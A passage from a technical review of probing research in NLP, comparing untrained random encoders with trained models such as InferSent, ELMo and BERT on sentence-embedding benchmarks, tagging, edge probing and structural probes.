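| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 87.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Subjectivity (SUBJ) | 91.3 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
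| Film reviews (SST2) | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| Question type (TREC) | 81.5 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Entailment (SICK-E) | 78.7 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 86.3 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 73.4 | 72.4 | 76.2 |

In Wieting and Kiela's results, echo state networks do best among the random encoders on all but two tasks, although they write that these networks do best on all tasks. BOREP is ahead on question type, and both other random encoders are ahead on paraphrase. These differences are about the size of the variation between seeds. On question type, for example, the echo state network's score has a standard deviation of 1.0.

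In this table, InferSent beats the plain average of embeddings by 4.7 points, and the echo state network closes half of that gap. BOREP, which ignores word order, closes 2.0 points of it. Most of the random encoders' gain over averaging therefore comes from a wider vector and different pooling, not from processing the sentence as a sequence.

InferSent's lead over the echo state network varies widely by task. It is 6.3 points on product reviews and 3.2 on entailment, which closely resembles InferSent's training task. The lead is 0.3 points on question type, and InferSent is slightly behind on subjectivity. SkipThought beats the echo state network on five of the six single-sentence tasks but falls behind on the two that compare sentences.

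The gaps may be small because benchmark scores depend mostly on how well a vector captures which words a sentence contains. Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, Conneau and colleagues found that word content was the only probing task whose scores rose with those of every downstream task. But Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) note in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* that in another group's scores for 11 encoders, word content had an average correlation of only 0.04 with downstream performance, the lowest of any probing task. The 40 sets came from similar architectures and the 11 encoders were more varied, so the correlation seems to depend heavily on which encoders one compares.

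### Probing tasks with and without word order

The ten probing tasks separate the encoders much more clearly. Wieting and Kiela's scores on two of them show the contrast.

| Encoder | Word content | Bigram shift |
|---|---|---|
| BOREP | 97.1 | 49.8 |
| Echo state network | – | 62.9 |
| InferSent | 93.5 | 57.3 |
| SkipThought | – | 69.4 |

BOREP scores high on word content because of how max pooling works. If a sentence has 20 words with unrelated embeddings of similar length, each word supplies the largest value in about a twentieth of the 4,096 coordinates. Roughly 200 coordinates then depend on that word alone, which is plenty for a linear classifier to recognise it.

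Training can make words harder to recover. In the InferSent paper, Conneau and colleagues counted how often each word position supplied the maximum in max-pooling. In the untrained LSTM, the counts were fairly even, with somewhat more at the two ends of the sentence. After training, they were concentrated on the words that carry most of the meaning, which leaves fewer coordinates for the other words.

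An encoder can score low on word content and still retain the words. In the 2018 study, a max-pooling LSTM trained to reproduce its input scored 17.5%, against 88.8% for the untrained one. A network cannot reproduce a sentence without retaining its words, so Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores them in a form that their probe could not easily decode. An untrained encoder can therefore beat a trained one because its vectors are easier to decode, even if they contain no more information.

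Bigram shift, by contrast, tests sensitivity to word order. The probe must tell "What are you doing out there?" from "What you are doing out there?", but BOREP gives both sentences the same vector, so its 49.8% is chance. The echo state network is sensitive to order and reaches 62.9%. It hasn't learned which orders are normal in English, but the classifier learns this from the 100,000 labelled sentences. The classifier doesn't need much grammar, since a simple one that counts pairs of adjacent words scores 63.8% in Conneau and colleagues' study.

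InferSent scores below the echo state network here, which suggests that training on entailment does little to make a network encode local word order. In the 2018 study, the max-pooling LSTM likewise scored 70.6% untrained and 65.1% after training on entailment. SkipThought does best. It is trained to predict the wording of neighbouring sentences, a task for which order matters more. A random encoder can therefore match a trained one on average while scoring much higher or lower on particular properties.

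The two studies disagree about random LSTMs. Wieting and Kiela's LSTMs scored 55.2% on bigram shift and 49.7% on odd man out, while Conneau and colleagues' scored 70.6% and 73.3%. The odd-man-out score matters most, because a replaced word's position doesn't indicate whether it fits, and a random network hasn't learned which words go together. Conneau and colleagues cited the 73.3% as a sign that the architecture itself encodes useful priors. That interpretation is hard to defend if a similar network performs at chance.

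The choice of probe doesn't explain the discrepancy, since Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM did almost as well with logistic regression (70.3% and 73.0%) as with a nonlinear probe. Padding might explain it, because software usually processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with blank positions. If the maximum includes those positions, a sentence's vector depends partly on the other sentences in its batch. This could reveal whether a word had been replaced only if sentences with the same label tended to share a batch. Wieting and Kiela show that padding affects downstream scores, but they did not repeat the test on the probing tasks, so the cause is uncertain.

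### Matching the dimensions

Before this work, researchers often compared a trained encoder with the average of its word embeddings. For InferSent, this meant comparing 4,096-dimensional vectors with 300-dimensional ones. A two-class logistic regression has 4,097 parameters on the larger vectors and 301 on the smaller ones, and points are generally easier to separate in more dimensions, as Cover's theorem implies. InferSent's advantage over averaging could therefore come from its training, its size or both.

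Wieting and Kiela found that random encoders' scores rise with dimension, quickly at first and then more slowly. They recommend comparing encoders at equal dimension and using a random encoder of that dimension as the baseline. Dimension matters a lot on question type, where the plain average is 6.7 points behind InferSent, but BOREP, with the same embeddings and 4,096 dimensions, is 0.6 points ahead.

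Eger and colleagues confirmed the effect without random matrices, by training larger word embeddings and averaging them. Two trained encoders, the 512-dimensional Universal Sentence Encoder and the 700-dimensional Sent2Vec, had little or no advantage over averages of the same size. However, size does not help every encoder. Conneau and colleagues found in 2018 that a larger vector improved probing scores for an LSTM trained on entailment but not for one trained on translation.

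Dimensionality also needs to be matched when the random encoder is the larger one. A random encoder can be widened without any training, and Wieting and Kiela took theirs as far as 24,576 dimensions. Such an encoder has the same kind of advantage over a 4,096-dimensional InferSent that InferSent had over the 300-dimensional average. Eger and colleagues also question the reliance on logistic regression, which favours large vectors, and recommend reporting results from a nonlinear classifier as well.

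The ranking of encoders can change with the classifier and the amount of labelled data. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested seven encoders, including a random LSTM, with four classifiers and between 2,000 and 100,000 training sentences. Scores under logistic regression and a nonlinear network had an average correlation of 0.79, but the correlation fell to 0.48 for some combinations of training sizes. The standard size of 100,000, which Conneau and colleagues used, was one of the two least stable. Rankings in English were also poor predictors of rankings in Turkish, Russian or Georgian.

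Removing the trained classifier altogether is a larger change. One benchmark in the InferSent paper measures how well the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors agrees with human judgements of similarity in meaning. InferSent reached a correlation of 0.70 and averaged GloVe embeddings 0.54, but an untrained LSTM on top of those embeddings reached only 0.39. With a classifier, the same untrained LSTM had done about as well as averaging or better on most tasks. Unlike a trained classifier, cosine similarity cannot learn to ignore uninformative directions in the vectors.

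Part of that deficit may come from how the vectors are scaled. On a similar benchmark, Eger and colleagues raised the correlation for averaged GloVe embeddings from 0.41 to 0.62 just by standardising the vectors, while InferSent stayed at 0.67. They did not test an untrained LSTM, so it is unclear how much standardising would improve its score.

### The contribution of pretrained word embeddings

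All three of Wieting and Kiela's encoders use pretrained word embeddings, so the 1.7-point gap doesn't include what those embeddings contribute. They measured that contribution by making the embeddings random too, and found that pretrained embeddings added 5.4 points on average, about three times as much as training InferSent's contextual weights did.

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) indicates which tasks need pretrained embeddings. It compares BERT with random token embeddings, after improving both by changing how the token vectors are combined and post-processing the result. On sentence similarity, the random embeddings came within 3.4 points of BERT. On sorting news articles by topic, they scored 43.4% and BERT scored 86.8%. Random embeddings can match two texts only if they share words. Similar sentences often have keywords in common, but two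 articles about football may not, and only pretrained embeddings give *goal* and *striker* similar vectors.

### Later tests of random encoders

In *Neural Language Priors*, Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues (2019) reran the three encoders and added random versions of other architectures. Their random LSTM scored about the same as Wieting and Kiela's, but their echo state network did much worse, scoring 70.4% instead of 78.1% on film reviews. Over the eight tasks in the table above, it scored 4.2 points lower on average than Wieting and Kiela's network, and lower than simply averaging the embeddings. Enguehard and colleagues used one fixed configuration instead of searching for the best. The original network's lead thus depended on choosing good settings, and selecting settings by their scores is a mild form of training.

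None of the added architectures gave a general advantage over BOREP. Random convolutional networks did slightly worse as their windows grew from one word to four, and a random self-attention network did worse still, scoring 68.0% on film reviews. The exception was a random TreeLSTM, which combines words in the order given by a parse tree. It scored 90.3% on question type, against 88.5% for BOREP in the same experiments, but its trees came from a trained parser, so it had access to learned syntax. Enguehard and colleagues conclude that an encoder needs training to exploit the information its architecture makes available.

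*Reservoir Transformers* (2020) places frozen random layers between trained ones and reports that this can improve performance. The trained layers can adapt to whatever the random ones produce, so the result is better evidence of how many layers need training than of what a random encoder can do alone.

*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (November 2026) tests whether pretraining still matters once a model has been trained to produce sentence vectors. Pretrained and randomly initialised Transformers receive the same sentence-embedding training, and the two pretrained models score 5.5 and 5.0 points higher than their random counterparts. The random weights here are only a starting point for training, and they include the word embeddings, so the gap also reflects the information that word vectors gain from pretraining.

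## Why do random LSTMs tag words almost as well as trained ones?

A tagging probe labels each word from a single vector, so its accuracy depends on how an encoder represents words in context, not on a pooled summary of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman used tagging to compare what LSTMs learn from different training tasks, with untrained LSTMs as a baseline. The untrained LSTMs came within a few points of the best trained one when the probe had all the labelled data, but fell far behind when it had only 1% of the data.

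### Four training tasks and two tag sets

Each trained encoder learned one of four tasks: language modelling (predicting the next word), English–German translation, skip-thought, or autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). Earlier comparisons had often mixed up the effects of the task and the training text, so Zhang and Bowman drew all the text from the same news collections. They trained encoders on 1 and 5 million sentences for every task, and also on 15 and 63 million for every task except translation.

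The encoders had two LSTM layers of 1,000 units, usually 500 in each direction. Zhang and Bowman trained the two directions of the bidirectional language model separately. A forward-only language model used all 1,000 units for the left-to-right direction. The untrained encoder had the same bidirectional design, and Zhang and Bowman drew its random weights twice.

Besides part-of-speech tags, the probes predicted supertags from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. A word of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and a word of category X\Y combines with a Y on its left to form an X. In "Soon she was running the office", *office* is a noun, N, and *the* is NP/N, so they form a noun phrase, NP. The verb *running* is (S\NP)/NP because it needs an object on its right and a subject on its left to form a sentence,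 S. In "she was running", the verb has no object, so its category is S\NP, but its part-of-speech tag is the same in both sentences.

There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags. *Generating CCG Categories* (2021) explains that researchers call supertagging "almost parsing" because giving every word the right supertag removes most of the ambiguity in the sentence's structure. Supertags also depend much more on context. Giving each word its most frequent tag gets 89.9% of part-of-speech tags right, but only 71.6% of supertags.

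### Accuracy with fewer labels

Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences, with the 1% sample containing at most about 500 sentences. The table compares the untrained LSTM's first layer with the best of the trained encoders, which was always a bidirectional language model.

| Task | Share of labels | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Gain from training |
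|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 3.3 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

The other random draw scored within 0.1 points of these figures, except on supertags with 1% of the labels, where it reached 62.0%, still just below the lookup table's score.

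A learning curve plots a probe's accuracy against the number of labelled examples it trained on, and the table gives three points on each curve. The curves also show sample efficiency, which is how few labels a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. On part of speech, the trained encoder does better with 1% of the labels (94.8%) than the untrained one does with all of them (93.7%), so pretraining reduces the labels needed by more than 99%. On supertags, the trained encoder's 83.9% with 1% of the labels lies between the untrained encoder's scores with 10% and 100%, so the reduction is between tenfold and a hundredfold. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) measures sample efficiency as the size of the smallest training set with which a probe's loss falls below a chosen threshold. The online code, a form of description length, instead adds up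 the losses along the whole curve.

The gain over the untrained encoder therefore depends on how many labels the probe gets, not only on the pretrained model. On part-of-speech tagging, it falls from 20 points to 3 as the number of labels grows. It would probably shrink further with more labels than the Penn Treebank has, since the last tenfold increase added 3.2 points to the untrained encoder's score and only 0.9 to the trained one's.

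*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) explains why such curves should eventually meet. It compares pretrained fastText vectors with random vectors, one per word type. Both kinds identify the word, so they contain the same information about its tag, and a sufficiently flexible probe with unlimited labels would do equally well on either. With limited labels, the probe extracts only part of that information, and how much depends on the vectors. In the paper's English part-of-speech experiments, the random vectors started far lower and slowly approached fastText. The same argument applies to an untrained LSTM to the extent that its states preserve the words of the sentence.

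About half of the 20-point gap at 1% is present in the embeddings. A probe on the language model's embeddings scored 89.7%, and one on random embeddings scored 79.1%. A sample of 500 sentences omits many of the words in the test set, and only pretrained embeddings help the probe tag those words.

The rest of the gap comes from the LSTM layers. With 1% of the labels, the trained first layer raises the embeddings' score by 5.1 points, but the random one lowers it by 4.6. With all the labels, the same random layer adds 3.5 points. Traces of neighbouring words are evidently useful only to a probe that has enough examples to learn what they indicate. This probe has more than a million weights, and 500 sentences contain only about ten thousand words, so it can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

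Training the encoder doesn't always help. With all the labels, the untrained LSTM beat every autoencoder on both tasks. It also beat the forward-only language model on supertags, 85.4% to 84.9%, even when that model had trained on 63 million sentences. A forward-only model has not yet read *the office* when it reaches *running*, so its state there can't encode that the verb has an object. Part-of-speech tagging depends less on later words, and the forward-only model did better on it, 95.4% to 93.7%.

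The ranking of untrained LSTMs and autoencoders can also reverse when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, the autoencoders' first layers scored between 78.7% and 82.3% on part-of-speech tagging, ahead of the untrained LSTM's 74.5%. Zhang and Bowman conclude that autoencoders learn something that helps when labels are scarce, but not rich syntactic features. If they had used only the full set of labels, their results would have suggested that autoencoding teaches an LSTM nothing useful for tagging.

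### The memorisation hypothesis

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on an untrained LSTM memorises. The LSTM's state at *running* contains traces of *was* and *the*, and a probe with enough labelled sentences can learn which tag goes with which combination of words. With 1% of the labels, the training data contains too few combinations for this to work.

They tested whether the states contain the necessary information by training probes to predict, from one hidden state, the word a fixed number of steps away. For example, given the state at *running*, a probe for the word two steps back should predict *she*. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. Every trained LSTM did worse on this test than the untrained ones.

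The trained encoders tag better than the untrained LSTM, even though neighbouring words are harder to identify from their states. Their advantage therefore can't come from making those words easier to identify, so they must contain something else that helps with tagging.

The test is weaker evidence about the untrained LSTM, because it shows that a probe could recover neighbouring words but not that the tagging probe relies on them. Its frequency limits also exclude *the* and other very common words, which are among the most useful clues to a neighbour's tag. Comparing layers gives more direct evidence that the tagging probe uses context. With all the labels, a probe on the untrained LSTM's embeddings scores 71.6% on supertags, and a probe on its first layer scores 85.4%. The first layer can add only information about the rest of the sentence, so the improvement must come from context.

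The probe might memorise combinations, for example that *running* after *was* is a verb, or it might learn general rules, for example that words after *the* are usually nouns or adjectives. The experiments don't distinguish between the two because both need traces of neighbouring words and many labels.

*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) applied the same test to pretrained models. Probes on BERT's vectors identified the next word in up to 62.3% of cases and the previous word in up to 51.2%, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. For words two steps away, the best result was 24.2%. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified either immediate neighbour in about 44% of cases. A probe on a pretrained model could therefore also be relying on the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims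 to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that beating an untrained encoder is not enough to show that a pretrained model has learned linguistic structure, because the model might simply compress the context better or retain a more useful part of it. Zhang and Bowman's result counts against the simplest version of this objection, since training their LSTMs made neighbouring words harder to identify. But the test gives credit only for the exact word. As Kunz and Kuhlmann point out, a vector that fails it might still identify a similar word, which would be nearly as useful for many tasks. For instance, a trained LSTM might record that some determiner came before *office* but not whether it was *the* or *an*. If so, it has still learned which words behave alike, but whether it has also learned how words combine into phrases remains open.

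### Layer patterns without training

Researchers often probe each layer separately and infer from the scores where a model stores a kind of information. In translation models, for example, earlier work had found that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in most of their trained encoders, and in the untrained ones too. The table shows accuracy with all the labels, using the language model trained on 15 million sentences.

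| Task and encoder | Embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, untrained | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Part of speech, language model | 90.6 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Supertags, untrained | 71.6 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Supertags, language model | 72.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The untrained LSTM has learned no syntax, so its first layer does better because of how stacked LSTMs pass information on. In the neighbouring-word test, immediate neighbours were easier to identify from the first layer, while more distant words tended to be easier from the second. Zhang and Bowman extended the test to random LSTMs with up to four layers and found that each further layer spread its information over a wider stretch of the sentence. The second layer's input already mixes several words, so its output carries less information about the word being tagged and its closest neighbours, which matter most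 for tagging.

A higher score in the first layer is therefore no evidence that training put part-of-speech information there. The trained language model's two layers score almost equally on part of speech, but the first scores 3.1 points higher than the same layer untrained, and the second 6.5 points higher. On supertags, the gains are 7.5 and 9.6 points. The layer where a probe scores highest can differ from the layer that training improved most.

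Kunz and Kuhlmann offer a similar explanation for why probes for part of speech tend to do best on BERT's lower layers and probes for sentence structure on its middle ones. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, and words two positions away at layer 6. Tasks that need a wider context might therefore peak later even if no layer specialises in syntax. Other researchers have compared the order to the stages of a traditional language-processing system. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not run this test on an untrained BERT, so it is unclear how much of the order comes from the architecture.

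Access to word identity doesn't explain every layer pattern. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed 25 modern language models and found that word identity is prominent in early layers but less accessible to linear probes in later ones. Inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, remains linearly accessible throughout. If the inflection probes depended on linearly readable word identity, their accuracy should have fallen in later layers too.

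### Memorisation in Transformers

Later studies tested the word-identity explanation on Transformers by changing the input or the test data. Acs and colleagues probed randomised versions of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and found that masking the words next to the target word, or shuffling the sentence, changed accuracy by less than one point. Probes on the random models' embedding layers were just as accurate, so the Transformer layers added almost nothing. In pretrained mBERT, by contrast, the surrounding words accounted for 41% of the probes' advantage over a fully masked sentence, according to an analysis that masked every combination of positions.

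These probes relied only on the identity of the target word, while those on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also used the neighbouring words. One would expect this difference if random attention adds only a faint average of the sentence to each word and a random LSTM gives the nearest words the most weight. The amount of labelled data may also matter, as Acs and colleagues had only 2,000 training examples per task.

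Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, removed the test items that a probe could have memorised, which they describe as those that also occur in the training data with a single label. On the Penn Treebank, they count 97.1% of the test words as memorisable. Looking up each word's most frequent tag gets fewer than that right, so their filter seems to be broader than they describe. It leaves only about 1,600 words, presumably those that don't occur in the training data or occur there only with other tags.

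On these remaining words, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on BERT with random weights. The drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply scores of about 97% and 83% on the full test set, so the gap grew from about 14 points to 35. With a linear probe, the filtered scores were 83.3% and 24.8%. Removing the items that a probe can solve from word identity will inevitably lower the score of an encoder that offers little else, so the 35-point gap reflects what the random encoder lacks more than how much BERT encodes. Still, the result confirms that the random encoder's score came mostly from familiar words.

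The random encoders lost more accuracy than the pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, but not when predicting whether two words are directly linked in the parse tree. On that task, BERT still scored 86.7% on the filtered Penn Treebank and its random version scored 80.1%, so memorised labels can't explain most of the probe's accuracy. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes a less drastic test, which compares accuracy on matched sets of test words that did and did not occur in the probe's training data.

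Word identity could also help on tasks that seem to need more than vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probes checkpoints of the Pythia language models on several tasks, including determining which of two numbers in a prompt is greater. If both numbers have two digits, a probe that recognises 84 can guess that it is probably the greater one. The paper's controls include a probe on the untrained checkpoint and a probe that receives only the prompt's tokens, which tests whether surface features are enough.

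### Very small training sets

Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's sixth layer with its own embedding layer and found that the embeddings did better when training examples were scarce. The embeddings led with up to 1,024 examples on naming the grammatical relation between two words, and with up to 512 on predicting whether two words are linked at all. With more examples, the sixth layer moved ahead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pretrained vectors made syntax easy to extract, because their advantage should then grow as labels become scarcer. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that words are easier to recognise from the embeddings, so the probe quickly learns simple cases such as the link between a noun and *the*.

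The size of the vectors matters here too. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers each, and the vectors from its first LSTM layer have 1,024. The LSTM layer beat the word vectors at every training size. But when Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled vectors beat the LSTM layer with up to about 2,000 examples. With all the data, the doubled vectors scored 72.9% and the LSTM layer 85.7%. Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very few labeled examples, a probe given vectors from BERT and similar models predicted grammatical relations worse than one that used only the frequency of each label. They attribute this to overfitting, because the vectors have many dimensions.

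These results don't contradict Zhang and Bowman's. Both comparisons with the embedding layer keep the pretrained word vectors, which supply about half of the advantage at 1%. Even Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set also has about ten thousand labelled words. But the results mean that the smallest training set is not the fairest test, because with so little data, the number of dimensions and the details of the probe's training can outweigh anything the encoder has learned.

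## How much does training add to ELMo when phrases and parse trees are probed?

A word and its immediate neighbours determine most part-of-speech tags, so tagging is easy for an untrained encoder. Labelling a phrase or recovering a parse tree depends more on how words relate across the sentence. Three 2019 studies compared ELMo on such tasks with random-layer encoders, which put LSTM layers with random weights on top of ELMo's pretrained word layer. Their results can look contradictory, because training accounts for over 70% of what ELMo's upper layers add in one study and only about a third in another.

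### ELMo's word layer and LSTM layers

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo. Its word layer passes 2,048 small filters over a word's characters, each responding to particular short sequences, and condenses the result to 512 numbers. Because the layer works from spelling, even a word that never occurred in training gets a usable vector.

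Two bidirectional LSTM layers follow the word layer. Each direction has 4,096 units, and a matrix compresses their output to 512 numbers, so the two directions together give each word a vector of 1,024. One direction learns to predict the next word and the other the previous word. Peters and colleagues trained the whole model on about 30 million sentences. Because this training included the word layer, a random-layer version of ELMo keeps much of what the model learned in pretraining.

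In practice, researchers usually mix the three layers. The vector for word *k* is

γ(*s*₀*h*ₖ,₀ + *s*₁*h*ₖ,₁ + *s*₂*h*ₖ,₂),

where *h*ₖ,₀ comes from the word layer and the other two from the LSTM layers. The weights *s* add up to 1, γ sets the overall scale, and all four numbers are learned separately for each task.

### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed edge probing to test many kinds of sentence structure with one type of probe. The probe receives the vectors in one or two spans of text and must label the single span or the relation between the two. It reduces each vector to 256 numbers, takes a weighted average within each span, and passes the result through a small neural network that gives a yes or no for each possible label. As in tagging, the probe's only information about the rest of the sentence is what these vectors contain.

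The spans come from human annotation. In "Atmosphere is always fun", for instance, the annotation already links *atmosphere* and *fun*, so the probe only has to identify *atmosphere* as the subject.

Tenney and colleagues first trained the probe on ELMo's word layer alone, as a lexical baseline, and then on the mixture of all three layers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

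| Task | What the probe predicts | Word layer | Full ELMo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the tag of one word | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 |
| Constituents | the type of a phrase, such as verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two linked words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 |
| Entities | whether a name refers to a person, a place and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
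| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 |
| Coreference | whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 |
| Proto-roles, first set | properties of a participant, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 |
| Proto-roles, second set | the same on other text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 |
| Winograd coreference | what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 |
| Relations | how two things are related, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 |
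| Average | | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 |

The LSTM layers add most on relations, semantic roles, constituents and dependencies. On relations, however, adding a plain list of the sentence's words to the lexical baseline closes more than 70% of the gap, since a word like *caused* often indicates the answer. A large difference therefore doesn't always mean that the model encodes the sentence's structure.

To find out how much of the difference comes from training, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's word layer and replaced every weight matrix above it with a random orthonormal one. This random encoder did significantly better than the word layer alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement. On the average scores, the random layers therefore account for at most 2.7 of the 9.1 points. The mixing formula also limits how much the random layers can lower the score, because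 the probe can put nearly all the weight on the word layer if the layers above it are unhelpful.

Tenney and colleagues also tested a baseline that changes how to interpret the 70%. They probed the word layer again, this time adding a convolution, which combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours. A convolution over one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between the word layer and full ELMo, and one over two neighbours on each side closed 79%. So although most of ELMo's improvement over the word layer depends on learned weights, a probe can get most of that improvement from the nearest words.

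These findings are compatible because the convolution is also trained, on the probe's labelled data. It can learn, for example, that a preceding *the* matters and which features of the next word to use. The random LSTM's output also contains information about neighbouring words, but the LSTM mixes it in a fixed, arbitrary way before it reaches the probe. Much of what ELMo's training adds may therefore be a usable encoding of nearby words, which a probe with enough labels can also learn.

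When it includes two neighbours on each side of a word, the convolution matches full ELMo on constituents and closes most of the gap on part of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles, such as the one who acts and the thing acted on. It falls further short on coreference, proto-roles and roles such as purpose and cause. ELMo improves less on those tasks, but a larger share of the improvement comes from distant words.

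In dependency labelling, the random encoder and the convolutions do best on adjacent words and get much worse as the words move apart. Full ELMo loses only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight others between them. Most dependency links in English are short, so an average over all links understates full ELMo's advantage. Later sections cover subsequent research that ran edge probing on a random BERT and measured the description length of labels under a random ELMo of the same design.

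### The structural probe

In edge probing, the probe is given the links and predicts their labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, instead tested whether a probe can find the links without labeling them. Their structural probe treats a parse tree as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

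*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article, illustrates this with "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." *Store* and *was* are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. *Chef* and *was* are one link apart, because the chef was out of food.

The probe is a single matrix *B*, which multiplies every word vector. For the vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ of two words, the predicted tree distance is the squared distance between them after multiplication:

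*d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

Training adjusts *B* to bring these predictions close to the true distances *d*_T over all pairs of words in all the training sentences:

minimise over *B*: Σ_s (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |*d*_T(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − *d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)²|.

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. A sentence has |*s*|² word pairs, so dividing by that number stops long sentences from dominating.

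Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason open, but geometry offers a possible explanation. Suppose every link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Two words three links apart are then separated by three perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Squared distances can therefore match any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. This is difficult for the probe because it must use the same matrix for every sentence.

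Researchers turn predicted distances back into a tree by building a minimum spanning tree. They link the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect, until the whole sentence is joined. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links in this tree, regardless of their direction or label. A second measure, the distance correlation, is the rank correlation between the true and predicted distances from each word to the others, so it also reflects whether the distances between unlinked words are in the right order.

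### Results on random and trained layers

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines on the Penn Treebank. The linear chain uses no vectors and links each word to the next. Another baseline probes ELMo's word layer, whose vectors contain no information about context or position. Decay0 gives each word a weighted average of all the word-layer vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving at each step away from the word. Proj0 runs one untrained bidirectional LSTM layer, with the same 1,024 dimensions as ELMo's, over the word layer.

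| Method | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, word layer | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The chain's score means that almost half the links in these trees join adjacent words. The word layer scores far lower because two occurrences of *the* in one sentence have identical vectors, so the probe can't match each one to its noun.

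Mixing in the neighbours fixes much of this, with or without training. If the words in a long sentence have unrelated vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two Decay0 vectors, leaving out the constant factor from averaging, is 0.67 for adjacent words, 1.5 for words two apart and 2.17 for words three apart, and it approaches 3.33 for distant words. Adjacent words are closest because they share most of their context, so the minimum spanning tree is the linear chain even before any probe is trained. A random LSTM's memory also fades with distance, so it should produce a similar pattern.

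Proj0 beats the chain by 10.9 points, while Decay0 beats it by only 2.8. The likely reason is that Decay0 doesn't distinguish the words before a given word from those after it, so *bites* has the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In a bidirectional LSTM, half of the vector depends on the words before *bites* and the other half on the words after it. Direction matters a great deal in English. In "the complex financing plan", the tree links *the*, *complex* and *financing* each to *plan*, but the chain gets only the last link right. The pretrained word layer indicates which words are determiners, adjectives and nouns, and a random LSTM adds traces of the following words to each word's vector. With this information, the probe can learn from the annotated trees to move a determiner closer to a noun further to its right.

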